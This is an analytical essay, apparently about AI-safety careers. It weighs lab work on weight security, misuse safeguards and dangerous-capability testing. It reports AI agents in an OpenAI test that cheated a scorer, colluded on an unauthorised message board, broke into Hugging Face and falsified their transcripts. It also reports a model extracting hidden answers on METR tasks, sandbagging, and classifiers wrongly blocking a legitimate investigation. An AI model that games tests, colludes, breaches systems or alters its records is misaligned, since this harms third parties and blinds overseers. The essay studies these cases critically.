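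Security is also easier once a lab has stopped. RAND's pessimism was about models that interact with the internet, and a lab that had stopped could take its most dangerous model offline, store it somewhere heavily guarded, or delete it. Keeping the weights safe until then is difficult while the lab is still using them every day, and one theft in that period could spoil an agreement years later.

### Why secure weights might encourage a race

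The main argument against security is that a prize nobody can steal is more worth racing for. Suppose two governments are competing to build the most powerful AI. For one of them, let *W* be the value of being the only one to have it, *L* the value if only the rival has it, and *E* the value if both do. Let *q* be the chance that whichever side loses the race steals the winner's model. Then winning is worth (1 − *q*)*W* + *qE*, and losing is worth (1 − *q*)*L* + *qE*. The reason to race is the difference between them:

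(1 − q)(W − L)

If theft is 90% likely, the government's incentive to race is a tenth of what it would be with perfect security. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 50%, that incentive becomes five times as strong. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that both sides know how good the security is and are equally good at stealing. But it illustrates how security strengthens the incentive to race by making victory more valuable and defeat worse.

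Two governments that both expected superintelligence to kill everyone would think winning and losing equally bad, so *W* − *L* in the formula would be zero and security wouldn't affect their reason to race. The argument therefore works only if the people in charge don't share the pessimist's view, which seems a fair assumption about the United States at the moment. Alper reports that President Trump has repeatedly played down warnings about losing control of AI and stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

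*Peter Jordan's quick takes* also suggests that securing labs could make things worse. Jordan argues that if security were obviously bad, companies might realise that criminals would misuse a dangerous capability and decide not to create it. This deterrent looks weak so far, since companies have kept building more capable models while acknowledging that they can't yet keep out the best state hackers. Jordan accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse.

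### Does it matter when the security arrives?

In an informal online exchange about the racing argument, one side started with the view that people are less keen to develop a technology they can't keep to themselves. A country that expects its opponents to catch up almost immediately has less reason to rush.

The other side replied that labs will eventually get extreme security, so what matters is when. Suppose a lab with weak security wants to make money, so it builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster despite the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately, and the US government then secures the lab so that nobody can steal its later models. But China is now also doing research much faster, so the US races to build systems far more capable than people in order to stay ahead. If the lab had been secure from the start, the US would have had a bigger lead and a stronger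 position in negotiations, and could have delayed the most dangerous step for longer.

This story reverses the racing argument, because security arriving late causes the race. It depends on commercial developers not caring much about theft by foreign governments, which fits how they have behaved. It also depends on the US using a bigger lead to wait, which a pessimist may find harder to believe.

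A defender of the racing argument could answer that a lab that had made no preparations would have to pause to improve its security, and that this pause would be useful in itself. The person arguing for early security doubted that a lab would pause if AI were advancing quickly. They also thought the pause would come too early, because it would be better to stop once we have transformative AI.

A pessimist can reject that last point. Stopping late makes sense if the powerful AI can then help solve alignment. Someone who doesn't expect this to work should prefer to stop earlier, before anyone has a model that speeds up research tenfold. Labs also sometimes slow down to fix their security, as OpenAI did in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack (iTnews, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*). But OpenAI was responding to what its own models had done. A lab might react differently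 to a theft, since slowing down would help the thief.

The two sides also disagreed about whether extreme security is possible. The sceptic expected that labs would never achieve it against nation-states, because attackers have such an advantage over any system that is online or that thousands of employees use. If so, security engineers can create neither the protected lead that would encourage a race nor the lead that a country might use to slow down.

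A pessimist should probably judge each security level separately. SL3 security would keep dangerous models away from criminal groups without stopping the strongest governments from stealing them. It would therefore limit the number of groups that hold such models while giving governments little extra reason to race. Moving from SL4 to SL5 is riskier because it could protect one country's lead. A pessimist should favour that step mainly if they expect the leading country to use its lead to slow down or negotiate.

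### Is strong security achievable, and what would it cost?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think protecting AI from sophisticated states is hopeless or not worth the lost research. He agrees with much of their case. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and states will spend heavily. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Labs also rely on huge amounts of third-party software, and their employees complain even about using a company phone.

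He answers that labs could largely give up on keeping research ideas secret and concentrate on the weights of their few most important models. He thinks these can be protected because the files are big, few people need direct access to them, and other fields have protected similarly valuable things. For example, nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it, and the organisations that verify websites' identities routinely protect the secret keys on which much of the internet relies.

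These comparisons show that strong security is sometimes possible, but a frontier model is harder to protect than a nuclear weapon or a secret key because it has to answer millions of questions a day and do many kinds of work. Brundage proposes that several people should have to approve any transfer of the weights out of the data centre, that equipment at both ends of each cable should let through only certain kinds of data, and that well-funded teams should keep testing the defences by trying to break in. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than making another one. He doesn't claim that labs are close to this, and thinks they will need government help and shared research to get there.

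Strict security would be a daily nuisance for a lab's researchers. They would wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools. They couldn't freely export data, in case it revealed something about the weights, and they could discuss their results with fewer colleagues. They might also lose the help of the lab's newest AI models, a loss that would matter more as those models took over more of the research.

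Some people in AI safety worry that protecting weights would slow alignment research more than it would slow the work that makes models more capable. Much alignment research involves training the strongest model in various ways and seeing how it responds, which requires wide access to the model. Losing that access is a serious drawback for an optimist, but not for a pessimist, who expects little from the research and may welcome the slowdown.

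There is little direct evidence about the size of the slowdown. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, but these also cover alignment and monitoring, so we can't tell how much of the delay comes from security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for research ideas to change how a lab works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They think protecting ideas would disrupt research more than protecting weights, because ideas are in so many places.

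However much security measures slow a lab down, its security staff will try to reduce the slowdown. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, they want better security without slowing development. The SL5 standard is meant to keep data centres productive as well as secure, and Anthropic's security experiments measure how much new restrictions hinder researchers. Someone who took a security job to slow the lab down would be hoping to fail at part of it, because full success would leave the lab safer from thieves and almost as fast as before.

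The slowdown would be more useful to a pessimist if every lab had to accept it. Brundage says that a company can't adopt a measure that halves its speed while its rivals carry on. A government that required strong security everywhere would remove that problem, and the delay would no longer be limited to one company's lead.

### What decides whether the job helps

Nobody has measured how weight security affects the chance of a halt, so a pessimist has to judge how people will behave, and especially what the leader would do with a protected lead. A government that took the danger seriously could use the lead to wait and to bargain, and secure weights would make its promises easier to trust. It would have more to gain from going faster if it cared mainly about beating China.

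The value of protecting weights also depends on who is likely to steal them. Security against criminal groups keeps a dangerous model from people who couldn't have made it themselves, and there are few objections to that. If the likely thief is a rival government already close behind through distillation and its own research, preventing the theft may gain only a few months, and the effect on racing could outweigh that gain.

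On these arguments, a pessimist has a fairly good case for helping a lab reach SL3 and somewhat beyond. The case for SL5 depends on politics. A pessimist who expects the US government to start negotiating a halt within a few years should want SL5 security as soon as possible, because it takes years to build and a single earlier theft could undermine the agreement. A pessimist who expects an all-out race has reason to doubt that SL5 would help.

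### Why the work mostly has to happen inside a lab

RAND aimed its recommendations at the labs. Only a lab can gather the copies of its weights in one place, decide which employees lose access, or rebuild the systems its researchers use. A lab's security staff need to know details of its network and weaknesses that it can't responsibly share with outsiders. Much of their work is persuading colleagues to accept restrictions they dislike, which is difficult for an outsider to do.

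Outsiders can still develop the methods. RAND defined the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and one of the report's co-authors runs a security company, Irregular. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and developing a standard that labs could adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Brundage would like governments and charities to pay for better confidential computing and for free software that lets employees use a model without being able to take it. Any lab could use the results, so this work doesn't favour one company over another.

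A pessimist who is unwilling to work for a lab could reasonably choose one of these projects. But none of them protects any weights until a lab installs it, keeps it running and stops its own staff from working around it. At the highest levels, government security agencies may do some of that work, and they are the most likely employer for someone who wants to do it outside a lab.

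## Does preventing misuse matter if misaligned AI is coming anyway?

A lab can refuse to help someone make a nerve agent even if nobody ever learns to control a superintelligence, because the danger comes from what that person wants. Preventing misuse also brings benefits soon, which matters to someone who doubts there will be a distant future. The size of the benefit depends on how often safeguards stop an attack that would otherwise have happened, and on how soon the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

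### How a lab keeps people from misusing a model

Labs first train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it does, but this doesn't always work. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer, sometimes gave small amounts of help with developing chemical weapons.

Classifiers add a check outside the model, so a lab can broaden or narrow them without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The company launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with much broader restrictions, covering a wide range of research that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

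Broad restrictions also hinder legitimate users, including people dealing with a misaligned AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable, which were meant to stop human criminals, misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

Labs also watch accounts over time, because each request in a dangerous project can look harmless on its own. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). It also overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. The totals cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so they are a poor measure of how many dangerous people the company stopped. In serious cases,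 investigators trace related accounts, warn other labs and the authorities, and publish some of what they find.

Finally, a lab can check who its customers are. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question about a virus, and a classifier can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to provide advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with classifiers still restricting the most dangerous content.

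### What Anthropic caught

In September 2026, Anthropic described misuse it had found since the previous December, including five cases in biology. In three of the five, its classifiers let most or all of the work through, although *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News) both reported that the company had blocked such work.

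| Research | What the safeguards did |
| --- | --- |
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers as the stated goal | Let most of the work through |
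| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic says it designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these last two projects involved experts studying new compounds. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, countries and institutions, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from checking its account. The cases are decent evidence that some researchers go to great lengths to use American models for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, but they don't show that a safeguard prevented a weapon.

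The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a reseller, which began sending questions Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts, but its operators returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the research. The safeguards seem to have achieved more in the bird flu case. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two weak ones, and Anthropic thinks the help those models gave was mostly clerical.

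Hackers have done harm that is easier to see. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it was finding criminals, activists and lone individuals who worked the same way. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but the records had already been stolen.

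Account monitoring often works like this, protecting later victims but not the first. Anthropic also found a group in Yemen using Claude to write missile guidance software. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

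Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The stricter safeguards on these models may have worked, attackers may have found the weaker models good enough, or the investigators may have missed something.

### How much does a model help a novice?

The best experiment on this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had goals but no instructions. The main test was whether they could complete three steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

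Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The models may have helped with parts of the work. For example, 69% of the AI group grew the cells, against 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

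The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the result roughly measures what a novice could have gained from them without that safeguard. It suggests that classifiers weren't preventing much in mid-2025, at least among novices. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

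The models have also improved. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that the 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research, but it no longer says this about its current models. This is the company's own judgement, and it reflects uncertainty about the danger without measuring it. Still, a skilled biologist with a 2026 model is much more worrying than an undergraduate with a 2025 one, and the trial can't show how much difference safeguards make for the biologist.

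### How soon could an attacker get the same help elsewhere?

A closed lab can monitor and ban its users, but nobody can monitor and ban everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Those users can also remove the model's trained refusals. A closed lab's safeguards therefore keep a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model has the same capability.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on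 hacking, so the gap isn't obviously still shrinking.

These estimates may make the open-weight models look more capable than they are. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, even though the two were about equally good at hacking.

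None of this measures the gap for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses that will take defenders ten months to fix. Attackers who get the model immediately have ten months to exploit those weaknesses, but they have only six if safeguards hold them off for the first four while defenders start work. Each new model finds new weaknesses, so a misuse team has to delay attackers again each time.

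Four months is also a larger share of the future for a pessimist than for other people. If superintelligence is three years away, four months is a ninth of the time left.

Defenders have to use the time well, though. Epoch AI's October report on GLM-5.3 describes how the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A closed lab protects very little by refusing to help with such attacks, because criminals can already get that help from a model anyone can download.

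Misuse teams may be able to lengthen the gap by stopping distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a single campaign by Alibaba. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on such exchanges can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges barely mention those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. But even if a lab stopped all distillation, we don't know how far behind its competitors would fall. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that outsiders can't tell how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

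Governments could also restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models, which would keep closed labs' safeguards effective for longer. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that defenders need open models and that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't (quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

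A pessimist has an extra reason to favour restrictions, which would leave fewer groups able to build on the most advanced models. But a lab employee who argues for restrictions is also arguing against the lab's competitors. Transformer reports that the investor David Sacks has accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition.

### Is misuse the wrong thing to worry about?

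Some people who worry about losing control of AI think their field predictably worries too much about misuse. It might do so because misuse has a human culprit, which police and governments have dealt with for centuries. A lab can also work on misuse without questioning whether it should be building more powerful models. Even a terrible biological attack would probably leave most people alive, whereas pessimists expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

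But this compares the sizes of two problems, and someone choosing a job needs to know how much they can do about each. A pessimist thinks another alignment researcher would achieve almost nothing. Another good investigator might stop a gang from emptying people's bank accounts this year. Harms far short of extinction matter to the people who suffer them. In two weeks of April 2026, for example, Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps whose AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people, some of them seriously ill or in acute distress.

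The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model without safeguards would create a 3% chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, and that safeguards eliminate that risk for four months. That saves 10,000 lives on average. If 200 people build and run the safeguards, that is 50 lives per person. This would be an excellent result for a few months' work, even if everyone saved dies in a catastrophe five years later.

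In that case, the 50 people gain about 250 years of life between them. But if the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, bringing it forward by one second takes away about 254 years of life. So if the employee's work also hastened superintelligence by one second, the harm would roughly cancel out the good.

If the risk of an attack is much higher than 3%, the job would have to bring superintelligence forward by more than a second to cancel out its benefit. But for a pessimist who accepts this kind of arithmetic, the side effects of misuse prevention could easily matter more than the attacks it prevents.

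### Safeguards make a dangerous model easier to sell

The most important side effect is that safeguards let a lab sell a model it might otherwise have to hold back. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic hadn't released the earlier Mythos 5 to the general public, but it could offer a more restricted version as Fable. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI keeps the full cyber features for a small group of testers.

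Staff who prevent misuse made these products possible. Their work lets a lab sell to millions of ordinary customers while keeping the most dangerous features from most of them, and some of the revenue can pay for training the next model. Good safeguards may also reassure investors. Ortutay notes that Anthropic published its account of misuse while planning to go public that autumn.

How much this counts against the job depends on what the lab would do without the safeguards. If it would release the model anyway, the safeguards prevent harm and probably add little to sales. They might reduce sales by annoying legitimate customers. If the lab would otherwise keep the model private, the safeguards are the reason it gets released, and the people who built them share responsibility for the extra revenue and any misuse that gets through.

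The labs' statements point towards the second case. Their safety frameworks make protections a condition of release, and their job adverts describe misuse prevention as necessary for launching models. But a lab under competitive pressure might weaken the condition, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security requirement shortly before announcing that it had met the requirement. A lab could also keep a model from customers and still use it to speed up its own research. In that case, holding back the release would cost the lab money but wouldn't stop the work the pessimist fears most.

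The answer may also differ between jobs on the same team. An engineer who builds the classifier that a new model needs before launch helps get that model released, and so does someone who reduces false alarms so that more customers can use it. An investigator who tracks down criminals who use a model already on sale has less influence on whether the lab releases the next one. A pessimist who wants to protect people without doing much to help the lab sell more powerful models should prefer the investigator's job.

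## What does testing for dangerous capabilities achieve if nobody can fix the danger?

Misuse teams can only guard against abilities they know a model has. Dangerous-capability assessors find out what those abilities are, and their results can also give somebody a reason to slow down or stop. A pessimist should care most about this second use, because people don't need to know how to align a model to decide not to build it.

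### How an assessment works

Assessors begin by choosing a way that a model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI lists an ability only if it can measure the ability and sees a plausible route from it to severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something people couldn't already cause with existing tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair.

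Each threat has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a weapon unlike any known one.

Next, assessors build tasks that stand in for harms they can't safely test directly, such as starting an epidemic. They might ask the model why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, or ask it to find flaws in a piece of software. Many of these tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold.

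The assessors then try to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may find a better technique later.

Finally, a group of company leaders compares the results with the threshold. They can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. They judge all the evidence together, so a model can score well on the automatic tests without getting the higher rating.

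### Stopping without a fix

Testing can reduce risk without any progress on alignment. If tests show that a model could do AI research on its own, and a rule or an official requires a response, the lab may restrict the model or stop building it. Under OpenAI's rule, for example, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security good enough for that level.

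The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the stricter this rule becomes. Engineers can build safeguards against customers who want to hack a bank. But a pessimist thinks nobody can build adequate safeguards against a superhuman AI researcher with goals of its own, so applying the rule honestly would stop development for good.

The people who apply the rule are probably not pessimists, though. OpenAI's list of arguments that could justify a release includes evidence that the model consistently follows instructions and shows few signs of deception, but a pessimist expects a capable, deceptive model to produce the same evidence.

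Testing can also fail at an earlier step. The lab may not be testing for the right threat. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't think the risks fitted its definition of severe harm. Or the tests may miss an ability, either because the assessors' methods are poor or because the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's fallback for sandbagging is to err on the high side when estimating what the model can do. Capability tests therefore depend partly on alignment, since a misaligned model has a reason to hide its abilities.

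A threshold can also come too late. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical capability in AI research requires AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and to keep up that pace for several months. A lab that waited three months for this evidence could have advanced about three generations by then. OpenAI acknowledges that this indicator lags, and its other definition, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning.

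Even a clear result at the right time may not stop anyone. OpenAI's leadership can reject its assessors' recommendations. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own, provided that it admits this publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI's rules also don't bind other labs.

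The value of a better test depends on how likely people are to respond effectively to what it finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a 60% chance of revealing a danger, and a 50% chance that people respond effectively if it does. Testing then averts the danger 30% of the time. A better test that reveals the danger 80% of the time would avert it 40% of the time. But if an effective response is only 5% likely, the same improvement raises the total from 3% to 4%. A pessimist considering this work therefore has at least as much reason to ask who will act on the results as to ask how good the tests are.

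The law does little to guarantee that labs respond to dangerous test results. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. However, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* found that the American state laws require labs to describe their safety practices, and one requires an audit of those practices, but none sets a minimum standard.

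### What the Critical rating changed

GPT-6 Astra is the best available example of what happens when a test comes back positive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

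The assessors then collected more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but the assessors worried that it might have seen the material in training, so they built another test from 20 more recent flaws. It did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model two days later, with the strongest hacking features restricted.

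OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and continued some of the rest, though a reader of the framework might have expected a longer stop. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Eleven days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as planned.

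OpenAI says Astra's safeguards reduce the risk enough to satisfy the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the original 2023 version, too, the company could continue developing a model only if it rated the risk "high" or lower after adding safeguards. In both versions, OpenAI has to stop only until its safeguards are good enough.

The rating changed how OpenAI handled Astra. From 7 August the company monitored all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to that work. It estimated that this kind of monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. In tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber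 tools* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the test results. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks in response. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it had already restarted its largest training run.

Assessors found a dangerous ability before release, and OpenAI kept most customers from using it. This is fairly encouraging for someone worried about criminals but much less so for a pessimist about alignment, because the model exists, OpenAI can use it internally, and work on its successors continued. The rating made development safer and somewhat slower at one company, so there is at least some chance that a dangerous test result will lead a company to accept a delay.

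### Three measurements of one model

Astra's assessors had fairly direct evidence, since an attack on a browser either works or doesn't. It is harder to measure how close a model is to doing AI research by itself, the ability that matters most for superintelligence.

The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

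In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
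| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The result depends heavily on how assessors score cheating. Suppose a model tries ten day-long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if assessors discard those attempts. Its time horizon is below a day by the first score and above a day by the other two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

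How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, but someone worried about a model escaping human control might not, because finding a way around the rules is part of what would make the model dangerous. So METR's usual method, which gives the lowest of the three figures, could understate the danger.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI gave METR.

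METR found the cheating reassuring in one way. If OpenAI could detect and report behaviour this blatant, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned not to get caught.

OpenAI tested Astra with traps built from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model so far. It may be, but a misaligned model that recognised the traps would get the same score. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this kind of question by testing a finished model shortly before release, and would need deep access to the company's systems.

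These problems also matter for any agreement to limit AI, because governments and labs can't enforce a limit they can't measure. Late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

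### When the test does the damage

Good elicitation makes testing more dangerous. Assessors remove a model's refusals and give it powerful tools and difficult tasks, often with many copies running at once. If they don't contain it properly, they may let loose a more dangerous version than any customer could buy.

This is roughly what led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI started a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, which the company meant to keep isolated from one another. Some agents were accidentally given impossible tasks, and many of these looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

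Transformer had noted in July that Hugging Face hosted the answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents broke into another company's computers to get a good score, which didn't require a plan to take over the world or any hostility toward Hugging Face.

The attack harmed a company that had no part in the test, and none of the models was on sale when it happened. It also exposed two weaknesses in capability testing. By sharing their work, the agents did things that none could have done alone, so a test of one agent may underestimate what a thousand can do. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own behaviour, which assessors depend on to understand what a model did. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they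 evaluated.

Anthropic has disclosed that its models also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so the problem isn't limited to one careless team at OpenAI. In both cases, people made mistakes they could have avoided without solving alignment. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

An assessor who insists on proper isolation and monitoring can prevent harm, even if alignment fails later. This is a good reason for careful people to do the work. But these precautions mostly remove a danger that testing creates. Running a dangerous test also makes little sense if the result wouldn't change anyone's plans.

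The break-in led OpenAI to pause training and rebuild its training systems, which may have slowed the company more than its planned assessments did. Warnings can evidently change a lab's behaviour, but accidents are a terrible source of them, and the next one could be much worse.

### Do the tests teach labs what to build?

A pessimist might also worry that assessors help the people who make models more capable. Developers can use a hard test as a target. Elicitation may uncover techniques that improve a product, since tools that help a model find flaws during a test could also help a paying customer find them. The company can also learn from a high score where its model has an advantage.

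There are hints of this in OpenAI's treatment of hacking. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November 2026, about two months after it rated Astra Critical. But this doesn't show that the assessments led to the product, because OpenAI had already planned to offer Astra's hacking features to people who defend computer networks, and people would have wanted such a product without any safety tests.

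The strength of the objection depends on the test. Almost no honest customer wants help making a nerve agent, so tests of that ability give product teams little they can use. Hacking is a mixed case because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Tests of whether AI can do AI research are the most worrying, since labs badly want their models to do it. Unfortunately, pessimists also need these tests most, because they could give warning of superintelligence.

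Labs already test their models' research and coding ability, so one more assessor probably adds little to what the developers know. An assessor is more likely to help developers make models more capable if they invent a new way to get better performance or build tasks that developers can train on. They could reduce this risk by keeping the tasks away from training teams and reporting only whether a model has reached a threshold. Before accepting a job, a pessimist should find out whether the lab would allow this.

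### Testing from outside the lab

People can also do this work without joining a lab. Until recently, outsiders could often test a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor inside the lab, long before outsiders get to test either model. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It sells monitoring tools and hopes to do this kind of evaluation itself, so it would benefit if labs agreed, but the argument seems right.

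OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier, and by November 2026 it required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and from there to customers. The main advantage of being an inside assessor is taking part in these reviews from the beginning, and the main disadvantage is that the lab controls what the assessor may tell anyone else.

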